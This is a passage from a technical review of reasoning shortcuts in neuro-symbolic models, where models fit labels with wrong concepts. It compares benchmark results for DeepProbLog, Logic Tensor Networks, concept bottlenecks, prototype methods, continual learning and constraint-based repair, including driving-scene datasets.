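| | Concept bottleneck, some labels | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.09 | – |
| | Plain network | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.29 | – |
| | CLIP features | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.48 | – |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.69 | – |
| | Logic Tensor Network, entropy term | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.00 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck, some labels | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.00 | – |
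| | Plain network | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.17 | – |
| | CLIP features | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | – |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| | Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| | Concept bottleneck, some labels | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| | Plain network | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
| | CLIP features | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
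| MNMath | DeepProbLog | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck, some labels | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | – |
| | Plain network | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – |
| MNLogic (XOR of four bits) | DeepProbLog | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 ± 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.01 | – |
| | Plain network | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.10 | – |

### Where label and concept scores diverge

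Random guessing provides a baseline for the concept scores. If all values are equally common, guessing would score about 0.10 on digits, 0.33 on Kand-Logic's three shapes and three colours, and 0.50 on bits. On these tasks, no model without concept labels did noticeably better than guessing, and several did worse. The comparison is less clear on SDD-OIA, where the expected score from guessing depends on how common each concept is.

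The gap between labels and concepts is widest for DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd, with 0.94 for labels and 0.06 for concepts. Its collapse of 0.61 means the extractor used only about four of the ten digits. The extractor could produce such scores by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and by reading 1 and 9 as 5, 3 as 7, 5 as 1, and 7 as 3. All eight training sums would then be correct even though every digit was wrong, and the collapse would be exactly 0.6.

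On MNLogic, DeepProbLog predicted 99% of the labels correctly but only 51% of the bits. The bit accuracy had a standard deviation of six percentage points across runs, which fits runs that each flipped two of the four bits. Each bit had its own network in this experiment, so the extractor could flip any even number of bits without changing the XOR. Bortolotti and colleagues instead take the 51% as a sign that the models had no preference between the correct reading and the shortcut that flips every bit. But if some runs had read every bit correctly and others had flipped every bit, the accuracy would have swung between 100% and 0%.

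A reasoning shortcut in the strict sense requires the best possible fit to the training labels, so a low concept score alone does not establish one. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the Logic Tensor Network had a label F1 of 0.66, so it may have failed to learn the task. The same applies to MNMath, where the models had to predict whether each of two equations between handwritten digits was true. The bottleneck model and the plain network had identical label scores, with almost no variation between seeds, which suggests that both learned to give the same simple answer. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that all the tasks induced shortcuts in all the models. The table supports this for the models with high label scores, but less convincingly for the rest.

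### Does any architecture do better?

No architecture scored best on every dataset. DeepProbLog had the highest label score on MNIST-EvenOdd and MNLogic, the classifier trained on CLIP features had the highest on Kand-Logic, and the plain network had the highest on SDD-OIA. Of the two neuro-symbolic models, DeepProbLog learned slightly better concepts on SDD-OIA, and Logic Tensor Networks learned better ones on Kand-Logic, though with the help of the entropy term. rsbench did not include the semantic loss, so the only scores here for that method are from 2023, when it fitted the labels best but learned concepts as poor as those of the other models.

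The bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task where it received concept labels, but the labels explain this more than the architecture does. On MNIST-EvenOdd, its score of 0.44 is close to the expected score of a model that reads the four labelled digits well and few of the others. With addition fixed, reading 4 and 9 correctly would in principle determine the other eight digits through the training sums. But a bottleneck model learns its own rule, so labels for some digits do not constrain the rest in this way.

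On Kand-Logic, the bottleneck model had by far the highest concept score but the lowest label score, 0.36. A model that gave every example the same answer would score 0.33 if positive and negative examples were equally common. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low label score to the linear layer, which isn't expressive enough for a rule about matching shapes and colours.

The entropy term may explain some of the differences in collapse. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.69 without the term, and the Logic Tensor Network had none with it. The Logic Tensor Network's concept score was still only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for DeepProbLog, so a model can use all the concept values without using them correctly. On SDD-OIA, where neither model had the term, both collapsed heavily. DeepProbLog's collapse of 0.86 implies that it predicted roughly a sixth or a seventh as many distinct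 combinations of concepts as the test scenes contained.

### What pretrained features change

Pretrained features improved label scores much more than concept scores. On Kand-Logic, switching from the plain network to CLIP features raised the label score from 0.72 to 0.99, while the concept score went from 0.33 to 0.32. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the label score rose only from 0.57 to 0.62. Handwritten digits probably resemble CLIP's captioned training images less than Kand-Logic's images do.

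The concept scores for the plain network and CLIP come from TCAV, which can miss concepts that a linear classifier cannot find. CLIP's features may therefore contain more information about shapes and colours than a score of 0.32 indicates.

CLIP also had the best out-of-distribution score on SDD-OIA, 0.81, compared with 0.47 for the plain network. This is not clear evidence for pretraining, because the test measures different things in different models. In DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, a tester can replace the ordinary traffic rule with the ambulance rule and see whether the concepts still give the right action. A plain network has no explicit rule to replace, so it presumably kept applying the old one, as did the classifier on CLIP features. Both had label scores of 0.90 or more on ordinary scenes, so both should have made about the same mistakes under the new rule. The 34-point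 gap probably reflects how well each handled unfamiliar scenes and the large variation between the plain network's runs.

The drop under the new rule is easier to interpret for the two neuro-symbolic models. DeepProbLog fell by 18 points and the Logic Tensor Network by 10, even though the Logic Tensor Network had a slightly lower concept score. That score is an average over 21 concepts, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong, and the ambulance rule mainly penalises confusion between pedestrians and red lights.

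### Later tests of the same models

Andolfi and Giunchiglia used standard DeepProbLog as a baseline for their prototype method in 2025. For this baseline, they report a concept F1 of 0.04 on MNIST-EvenOdd and 0.25 on Kand-Logic, compared with 0.06 and 0.25 in rsbench. The 2023 experiments found 0.001 on MNIST-EvenOdd. These scores are all so low that the differences between studies hardly matter.

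The label scores on MNIST-EvenOdd changed much more. Between 2023 and 2024, DeepProbLog's score rose from 0.85 to 0.94, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The entropy term is one likely reason for the fall, since Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that adding such a term reduced the label score of Logic Tensor Networks to 0.82. The networks and other settings may also have differed. The finding about concepts was the same in both years, but a ranking of architectures by label score would have changed.

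In Gao and Jiang's 2026 experiments with bird and cat photographs, described earlier, 97% of runs fitted the labels with wrong concepts. The share was the same for DeepProbLog on MNIST-Add in 2023, although the task, images and training method were different.

### Real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested only one of their three architectures, DeepProbLog, on the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, because it was the only one that guarantees the actions comply with the traffic rules. They compared it with two models trained with concept labels. The first was CBM-AUC, a bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura that learns the annotated concepts along with some unannotated ones. For the second, they trained the concept extractor only on the annotations, froze it, and then used DeepProbLog's rules to predict the actions. The scores are averages over ten runs.

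| Model on BDD-OIA | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, no concept labels | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| CBM-AUC, with concept labels | 0.708 | 0.621 |
| Extractor trained only on concept labels, then fixed rules | 0.648 | 0.603 |

On the synthetic tasks, perfect concepts would give perfect labels. Here, the extractor trained on the annotations had much better concepts than ordinary DeepProbLog, but its label score was almost seven points lower. A developer who chose between the two by label score would pick the one with worse concepts.

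The annotations are part of the cause. Marconato and colleagues found many scenes in which the car may turn left but the concepts that would permit it are marked as absent. A model that predicts those annotations correctly will therefore get the wrong action from the rules. DeepProbLog without concept labels can fit such scenes because it can predict any concepts that yield the right action.

With full concept supervision, concept F1 was still only about 0.6, so real scenes are hard to recognise even without ambiguity in the rules. DeepProbLog's 0.39 should therefore be compared with 0.6 rather than 1, but the gap of about 0.2 is still large. Its concept score had a standard deviation of 0.062 across runs, compared with 0.001 for its label score. Different runs evidently reached the same actions through different concepts, as one would expect if the task has many shortcuts.

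DeepProbLog scored somewhat higher on SDD-OIA, which has rendered scenes and the same 21 concepts, reaching 0.80 for labels and 0.49 for concepts. The two sets of images differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the higher scores is that the rendered scenes lack the hidden objects and contradictory annotations found in BDD-OIA.

BDD-OIA is the closest of these tests to practical use, but it is still small. The other tasks use images of a few digits, simple coloured figures or computer-generated scenes, and none has more than 21 concepts. All the tasks also assume that the rules are complete. A real driver may stop for a reason that no listed concept covers, such as a police officer's signal, and a model trained on that scene would have to predict a red light or an obstacle that isn't there to match the label. Nobody knows how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems, so benchmark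 scores can't be read as failure rates in practice.

### Forgetting when tasks arrive in sequence

A deployed model may have to learn new tasks after its original training. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task destroys what they learned from earlier ones. A common countermeasure is replay, which mixes some stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues examined whether fixed rules also help a model remember, and how shortcuts affect its memory.

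Their first benchmark, MNAdd-Seq, has no shortcuts. It splits MNIST-Add into nine tasks with two sums each, from 0 and 1 up to 16 and 17, so larger digits gradually replace smaller ones. They compared DeepProbLog, trained without concept labels, with a bottleneck model that had concept labels for 10% of the examples. When trained on all the tasks at once, both models reached about 96% accuracy on labels and 99% on concepts. The next table shows the models' average accuracy over all nine tasks after learning them one by one.

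| Training method | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, concepts | Bottleneck, labels | Bottleneck, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 6.9% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| Experience replay | 44.3% | 62.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% |
| Dark experience replay | 68.3% | 81.3% | 18.6% | 53.1% |
| COOL | 71.9% | 84.5% | 38.0% | 78.1% |

Experience replay repeats old inputs with their labels. Dark experience replay instead trains the model to reproduce its own earlier outputs on them. COOL, the method that Marconato and colleagues propose, stores the concept probabilities that the model gave to old inputs and penalises later changes to them. For a stored input x with old concept distribution q, it adds the penalty

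α · KL(p(c | x) ‖ q) − β · ln p(y | x),

where KL measures how far the new concept distribution has moved from the old one, and α and β are weights. Marconato and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average loss over all tasks. The bound is low if the old model did well on the old tasks, the new model does well on the current one, and the concept distributions stay close together.

Fixed rules clearly helped once there was some replay. DeepProbLog with dark experience replay had 81.3% concept accuracy, so if digit errors were independent, it would read both digits correctly in about 66% of pairs. It got 68.3% of the sums right, so nearly all its errors came from misread digits. By the same calculation, the bottleneck model's 53.1% concept accuracy should give about 28% correct sums, but it got only 18.6% because it had also forgotten part of its learned rule. But without any countermeasure,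 DeepProbLog did worse than the bottleneck model, so fixed rules are not enough by themselves.

### Concepts corrupted by later tasks

The other two benchmarks allow shortcuts. MNAdd-Shortcut begins with the four even sums from MNIST-EvenOdd, then uses all sums of two odd digits. Its out-of-distribution test uses new pairs, such as an even digit with an odd one. The second benchmark is a sequence of five CLE4EVR tasks, in which the model compares the shapes and colours of two objects. Each task introduces two new shapes and two new colours that do not appear in later tasks. The out-of-distribution images combine objects in ways that did not appear in any task.

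Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on both sequences with different amounts of concept supervision. In the table, DER++ is a version of dark experience replay that also stores the true labels.

| Benchmark | Method | Examples with concept labels | Labels | Concepts | Out-of-distribution labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | DER++ | none | 36.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| | COOL | none | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
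| | DER++ | 1% | 76.8% | 49.0% | 5.9% |
| | COOL | 1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| CLE4EVR | DER++ | none | 85.5% | 11.1% | 23.2% |
| | COOL | none | 70.7% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| | DER++ | 1% | 83.0% | 20.9% | 32.4% |
| | COOL | 1% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

With 1% concept labels, DER++ had a concept accuracy of about one half on the two-task benchmark and about one fifth on the five-task benchmark. A model would score this if it had correct concepts only for the most recent task. The labels for the earlier concepts had helped when those tasks were new, but later training replaced the concepts with a shortcut that still fitted the replayed labels.

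The out-of-distribution score on MNAdd-Shortcut fits this explanation. A model that classifies every odd digit correctly and every even digit incorrectly will get every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong. DER++ had 5.9% accuracy on the new pairs, although its label accuracy on the tasks it had trained on was nine points higher than COOL's. Increasing the share of concept labels to 10% raised its label accuracy to 82.1%, but its concept accuracy stayed at 49.4% and its out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 5.0%.

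COOL had no advantage without concept labels, because it then preserved concepts that were already wrong. With concept labels on 1% of the examples, or about 30 per task on MNAdd-Shortcut and 12 on CLE4EVR, it preserved most of the concepts. It needed about as much time as dark experience replay and slightly more memory. Both benchmarks used per-object extractors, and for CLE4EVR a separate detector located the objects first, so the results may not carry over to scenes that are harder to divide into objects.

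### When grounding is not enough

All the experiments so far concern wrong concepts. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) instead ask whether a model that has learned to connect images with symbols (grounding) can also combine those symbols in new ways (compositional generalisation). They question the assumption that good grounding automatically leads to this ability.

Their tasks are visual logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where the input is an image of the partly filled grid and the output is the solution. They designed three tests of generalisation:

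1. **New symbols:** the clues in training use some digits, such as 0 to 4, and the clues in the test use others, such as 5 to 9.
2. **New relations:** training uses only the rule that certain cells must all be different, and the test adds arithmetic rules.
3. **New chains of reasoning:** training uses easy puzzles, and the test uses puzzles that need longer and more complex strategies.

A standard Logic Tensor Network evaluates in a single step how well a solution satisfies the rules. Shahid and Rothe built an iterative version, iLTN, which keeps a table of the probability of each digit in each cell. At each step, the model measures how far the table violates the rules and adjusts the probabilities slightly to reduce the violation. It then makes the probabilities more definite so that later steps can build on the result. A small network determines when to stop.

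The rules use Łukasiewicz logic, which helps explain why the model may need several steps. Suppose a rule forbids two cells in the same row from both containing a 5. If one cell has a printed 5 and the other is empty, with each digit at probability 1/9, the statement "both are 5" has a truth value of 1 + 1/9 − 1 = 1/9. This slightly violates the rule, so the model lowers the probability of a 5 in the empty cell. If both cells are empty, the truth value is 0 and the rule changes nothing. Information therefore spreads from cells that are nearly certain, and harder puzzles need more steps to settle the last cells.

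Training compares the table with the correct solution after every step. The loss is

Σ γᵀ⁻ᵗ · CE(P⁽ᵗ⁾, Y), summed over the steps t from 1 to T,

where P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the table after step t, Y is the solution, CE is the usual classification loss and γ is a discount factor. If γ is below 1, later steps count more.

Shahid and Rothe compared the full iLTN with two other models. One was a "grounding-only" Logic Tensor Network trained to go from the image to the finished solution in one step. The other was an iLTN that received the symbols directly and never learned from images. They report that the grounding-only model failed to generalise, while the full iLTN had high accuracy on all three tests without further training and clearly outperformed both. They conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

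The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate grounding very well. The grounding-only model was trained on solutions rather than on the digits in the image, so it also had to learn to solve the puzzle, and in a single step. It may have failed because one step is too few, whether or not it had learned to read the digits. The test with new relations also favours the iterative model, because a user can add a rule to the step that checks for violations, and the one-step model seems to have no equivalent.

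The result for the model that received symbols directly is harder to interpret. It started with the correct digits, so on the same puzzles it should have done at least as well as a model that had to read them from images. If the test puzzles were images, it would have failed because it had never learned to recognise digits in them. The full model's success with new digits also needs an explanation, since if a 7 never appeared as a clue in training, the network had little basis for recognising an image of one.

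The experiment is less informative about models with exact inference layers. If DeepProbLog has the correct concepts, it can apply a new rule or a longer combination of rules without training on it, as long as the calculation remains feasible. A model needs a separate reasoning objective when it has to learn how to reason or can only approximate the reasoning. The bottleneck model on the parity task had the same difficulty with new pairs of digits, even with full concept labels.

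## How far do concept labels and extra constraints help?

Concept labels, extra rules and extra tasks can remove every shortcut from a small task if the developer chooses them well. For digits and simple shapes, one labelled image per concept is often enough. On real driving scenes, the same methods have so far improved the learned concepts only slightly.

### What concept labels rule out

Concept supervision trains the extractor on concept annotations as well as labels. With each annotation, a remapping counts as a shortcut only if it also leaves the annotated concept unchanged.

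If the green light is left out, the driving rule allows 26 shortcuts for an unrestricted extractor. Suppose developers annotate pedestrians in every frame, but not red lights. The extractor then has to read a clear road and a lone red light correctly, but it can still read a lone pedestrian, or a pedestrian with a red light, as either "pedestrian" or "pedestrian and red light". This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possible extractors, three of which are shortcuts. All four recognise pedestrians correctly, so the ambulance from the first section would be safe with any of them.

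Developers could instead annotate both concepts in only some of the frames. An unrestricted extractor can treat each combination of concepts separately, so annotating frames with only a pedestrian doesn't constrain how it reads frames with only a red light. The developers would have to annotate all three kinds of "stop" frame, because if they annotated just two, the extractor could still read the third in three ways.

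Concept labels generally have to cover every combination of concept values that shares its task label with another. In the worst case, as with XOR, every combination shares its label, so all of them need annotation. The full BDD-OIA task has far more combinations than training frames, so even if every frame were fully annotated, an unrestricted extractor could still misread combinations that never occur in those frames.

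A label constrains the model much more when the extractor processes each object separately, because it then classifies a 4 the same way wherever it appears. As noted earlier, labels for 4 and 9 should be enough to determine all ten digits on MNIST-EvenOdd. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this by labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set. The concept F1 was only 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.22 for the semantic loss.

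The shortcut count doesn't explain these failures, because it covers only models that fit the labels. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks got about three quarters of the sums right, so training got stuck before reaching a solution. DeepProbLog identified only 1% of the digits. The labelled digits, 4 and 9, make up a quarter of the total, so it misread nearly all of those too. The semantic loss model got 99% of the sums right, but it predicts the sum separately from the concepts. Adding an entropy term, which the next section covers, raised the concept F1 to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.31 for the semantic loss. Labels that are sufficient in theory may therefore not be enough without a suitable training method.

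### How prototypes use one label per concept

Prototype methods make each concept mean "similar to this labelled example". The version that Andolfi and Giunchiglia developed in 2025 works as follows:

1. A network converts each image into a vector, called an embedding.
2. For each concept, the method averages the embeddings of its labelled images. This average is the concept's centroid, or prototype. If there is only one labelled image, its embedding is the centroid.
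3. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c depends on the squared distance to its centroid m_c: p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²), where the sum runs over all the competing concepts c′.
4. The inference layer uses these probabilities to predict the label, and training reduces the label loss. If there are spare labelled images, training also rewards the network for classifying them correctly.

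For example, suppose the squared distance from an image's embedding is 1 to the centroid for 4, 3 to the centroid for 9, and much larger to every other centroid. The probability of a 4 is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the other image in the pair is clearly a 6 and the sum is 10, this image must be a 4, so training moves its embedding closer to the centroid for 4. To learn the one-to-one shortcut on MNIST-EvenOdd, the network would have to place unlabelled 4s near the labelled 9, unlabelled 6s near the labelled 1, and so on for every even digit.

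Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove a theorem about how the label loss moves an embedding. The gradient is

∇L = 2 Σ (∂L/∂y_c) · y_c · (m_c − m̄),

where y_c is the current probability of concept c and m̄ is the average of the centroids, weighted by those probabilities. Centroids close to the image therefore have more influence than distant ones. They argue that this doesn't happen in a standard network, but a standard softmax layer has a gradient of the same form. Since ‖z − m_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2m_c·z + ‖m_c‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every concept, the probabilities in step 3 are those of an ordinary linear layer with weights 2m_c.

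A standard network can change its weights for "4" until they fit images of 9s, whereas a prototype network recalculates those weights from the labelled 4 at every step. As the earlier sections showed, training tends to strengthen whichever concept is already more probable. With prototypes, that is usually the concept the image resembles, so this tendency helps.

A second result is that, under a clustering assumption, labelling one image per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every image of each concept. The assumption is that all images of a concept lie closest to the same centroid, and that different concepts lie closest to different centroids, though possibly the wrong ones. For example, if all 4s share a nearest centroid, and the labelled 4 is nearest to the centroid for 4, then the network reads every 4 correctly.

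The result depends mostly on this assumption, which excludes mergers from the start and is close to He and Li's assumption that the network already groups images correctly. The label loss doesn't guarantee it, since training could pull some unlabelled 4s towards another centroid while the labelled 4 stays in place. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks form such clusters.

### Results on digits and shapes

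Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled ten images for MNIST-EvenOdd, one for each digit, and nine for Kand-Logic, one for each combination of shape and colour. As a control, they pretrained the extractor in standard models on the same labelled images and more than 150 distorted copies. All values in the table are F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Model | Concepts, standard | Concepts, pretrained on the labelled images | Concepts, prototypes | Labels, standard | Labels, prototypes |
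|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| | Logic Tensor Network | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| | Semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| | Logic Tensor Network | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

On Kand-Logic, pretraining improved the concepts almost as much as prototypes did, so most of the gain came from the concept labels. The standard models had a label F1 of only about 0.33, no better than giving every example the same answer. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.94, but this compares a model that never learned the task with one that did. However, the rsbench version did learn the task, and its concepts were as poor as the standard model's.

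On MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes clearly helped, mainly by giving more reliable results than other uses of the same labels. The prototype models had standard deviations of at most 0.04. The best alternative for DeepProbLog, which combined pretraining with continued supervision on the labelled images, reached 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.26.

The lower label F1 for the semantic loss, 0.74, overstates the model's errors, because it still got 97% of the sums right. The training pairs have only three different sums (6, 10 and 12). If a model occasionally predicts a fourth, that sum may enter the macro average with a score of zero and lower the average to about 0.75.

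The method works less well when some concepts have no labelled image. For each of these concepts, it sets the centroid to the average of the known ones, plus a random offset. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled concept and to 0.42 with two.

### Searching for the reading that looks right

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) introduced Soft-PNet, which combines prototypes with a search over the readings that fit the label. Before training, a program builds a cache of combinations that satisfy the rules. For MNIST-EvenOdd, these are all 100 pairs of digits with their sums. For each training example, Soft-PNet then does the following:

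1. It selects combinations from the cache that give the correct label, scores them with the prototype probabilities and keeps the best K (20 for digit pairs).
2. When the example comes up again, it proposes a small change to each of these candidates, such as another pair of digits with the same sum. It always accepts a more probable candidate. It accepts a less probable one with probability (p_new/p_old)^(1/γ), where γ is a "temperature" that falls during training. This is a Metropolis walk, a standard sampling method.
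3. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to p^(1/γ). For each concept, it adds up the weights of the candidates that contain each value, and trains the network to match the result.

The full objective is L = L_proto + λ · KL(target ‖ prediction), where L_proto is the classification loss on the labelled images, KL measures how far the prediction is from the target, and λ is the weight on the KL term.

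Suppose the label is 10 and the two plausible candidates are 4 + 6, with probability 0.42, and 9 + 1, with probability 0.06. At γ = 1 their weights are 0.875 and 0.125, so the target for the first image is mostly a 4. At γ = 0.5 the weight of 4 + 6 rises to 0.98.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* presents this objective as a replacement for hand-made logical losses, but the two are closely related. With a complete cache and γ = 1, the gradient would equal that of the semantic loss, as it does for the weighted abductive targets described earlier. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Soft-PNet trains on only the highest-scoring candidate, which amounts to abductive learning with prototypes used to choose the pseudo-label. The objective stays the same across tasks, but a developer still has to design the cache and the proposed changes for each task. Sudoku and Kand-Logic also need a procedure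 that turns valid examples into invalid ones.

The table compares Soft-PNet with prototypes trained on the semantic loss and an earlier search method without prototypes. All the prototype models had one labelled image per concept. The Visual Sudoku task is to decide whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits is valid. Accuracies are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations given for concept accuracy.

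| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Search without prototypes | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 5.1% | – |
| | Prototypes, semantic loss | 85.4% ± 17.2 | 73.8% | 70.2 |
| | Soft-PNet | 96.4% ± 6.3 | 93.0% | 60.2 |
| Visual Sudoku | Search without prototypes | 31.8% ± 16.0 | 75.8% | – |
| | Prototypes, semantic loss | 98.8% ± 0.3 | 91.2% | 43.4 |
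| | Soft-PNet | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 89.8% | 21.5 |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes, semantic loss | 91.5% ± 2.3 | 83.8% | 89.8 |
| | Soft-PNet | 90.3% ± 2.2 | 81.6% | 76.5 |

The MNIST-EvenOdd test used only new pairs of an even and an odd digit. Soft-PNet got about 93% of the sums right, which is what its 96.4% accuracy per digit should give if digit errors are independent. Its wrong sums therefore seem to come from misread digits rather than unfamiliar pairs.

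Soft-PNet's advantage on this task is less certain. Its concept F1 of 0.96 is higher than the 0.83 (standard deviation 0.20) from the rerun of prototypes with the semantic loss, but no better than the 0.98 (standard deviation 0.01) that Andolfi and Giunchiglia originally reported. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* attributes the rerun's variation to runs that learned shortcuts. If so, prototypes are more sensitive to the training settings than the original results suggested. On the other two tasks, Soft-PNet mainly saved time.

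Sudoku shows why some labelled images are necessary. Renaming the digits throughout a 4×4 grid never changes whether it is valid, so 4! = 24 ways of matching images to digits fit the validity labels equally well. One chosen at random gets 25% of the digits right on average, and the search without prototypes scored close to 25%.

When the experimenters removed the prototypes from Soft-PNet, it still read 90% of the Sudoku digits correctly. It is unlikely to have learned to do this from validity alone, so this version probably still learned from the labelled images in some other way. Keeping only one candidate per grid did more harm, reducing digit accuracy to 73% and the F1 score for validity from 0.88 to 0.03, although the experimenters describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change. Removing the Metropolis walk made almost no difference.

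### Why driving scenes remain difficult

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 frames annotated for all 21 concepts, less than 1% of the training set. With prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and its collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. But label accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.63, and the standard deviation of the concept F1 was 0.15, larger than the improvement.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that don't require much annotation. The BDD-OIA result is consistent with this view, because the score doubled but was still far too low to rely on. The prototype model got 60% of the individual concepts right, whereas a model that predicted every concept to be absent would get about 88% right, because a concept is present in about 12% of the training frames on average. However, that model's F1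 score would be zero.

Full annotation also did not solve the problem in the 2023 experiments, where models trained with concept labels reached a concept F1 of about 0.6. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 0.39 in those experiments and 0.08 here, so the studies probably differ in their networks or in how they average the scores. The remedy did not produce concepts that a developer could safely reuse in either study.

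The clustering assumption is much less plausible for these images than for digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames in which pedestrians cross the road in front of the car. The annotators marked the pedestrians as present in one frame but not in the other, where the car was stopping for a red light anyway. Similar scenes can therefore have opposite labels for the same concept. Some annotations also depend on earlier frames that the model never receives, for example when a cyclist has already moved away.

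The method also represents each frame by a single vector, so the centroid for "no pedestrian" has to cover motorways, empty streets and busy junctions. Several concepts have only 100 to 200 examples in the training set.

Adding data with only action labels can make concept learning worse. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added frames without concept labels, a standard model's concept score fell sharply, presumably because the action labels increasingly outweighed the few concept labels. The score of the prototype model, trained on the same annotations, was much more stable.

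### Adding rules

Developers can also remove shortcuts by adding background knowledge, if the wrong readings violate it. In the driving task with the green light, an unrestricted extractor has 186,623 shortcuts if all eight combinations occur. Suppose that the developers add the rule that a light can't be red and green at once, and that no frame shows both. Of the six remaining combinations, two mean "go" and four mean "stop", so the number of shortcuts falls to 2² × 4⁴ − 1 = 1,023.

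The new rule excludes the simple swap of pedestrians and red lights, because an extractor that always made the swap would report a red light and a green light together whenever a frame showed a pedestrian and a green light. But an unrestricted extractor could read those frames correctly and still make the swap in all others. A developer who adds a plausible rule therefore has to count the shortcuts again, since the rule may remove most of them and leave a harmful one.

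*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* automates this process with a greedy repair procedure. Until no shortcut remains, a solver finds one, and the procedure picks one kind of input that the shortcut maps to the wrong concept and adds a constraint requiring that input to map to its true concept. Each round removes at least one wrong mapping and never the intended one, so the procedure must end. It doesn't always find the smallest repair, because doing so is NP-hard when the developer chooses from a given list of such constraints.

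Because rules can't refer to pixels, a developer can enforce "this kind of image is a 4" only by showing the network an image labelled as a 4. The repair is therefore a plan for concept supervision, and its length is a rough guide to how many labels a task needs. For the results in the table, Takemura and colleagues allow readings that merge concepts. They compare the greedy procedure with one that adds constraints at random, and run each for up to 100 rounds.

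| Task | Kinds of input | Fixed by greedy repair | Fixed by random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNMath | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kand-Logic, reduced | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

The digit tasks need one or two labels, but on BDD-OIA the greedy procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labelling. As in the earlier shortcut counts, the last four tasks used only a few artificial examples, so a full training set might need fewer labels.

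The failures are hard to explain. Once the procedure has fixed an input, no shortcut can misread it, so each greedy round fixes a new one. The procedure should therefore finish after at most 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA. Takemura and colleagues suggest that each constraint on SDD-OIA removes too few readings, but that would not stop the procedure from fixing all 21 outputs. The cause may instead be how the program represents these tasks.

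### Training on several tasks at once

In joint training, two or more tasks share one concept extractor, so an incorrect assignment of concepts can persist only if it fits the labels of every task. The tasks must be trained together or with suitable replay, because the continual-learning experiments showed that training on a later task can corrupt concepts learned earlier.

The ambulance rule would make a good second task for the ordinary car. In an emergency, the ambulance stops exactly when there is a pedestrian on the road, so its action amounts to a concept label for "pedestrian". If developers label every training scene with both vehicles' actions, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3, the same as when they label pedestrians directly.

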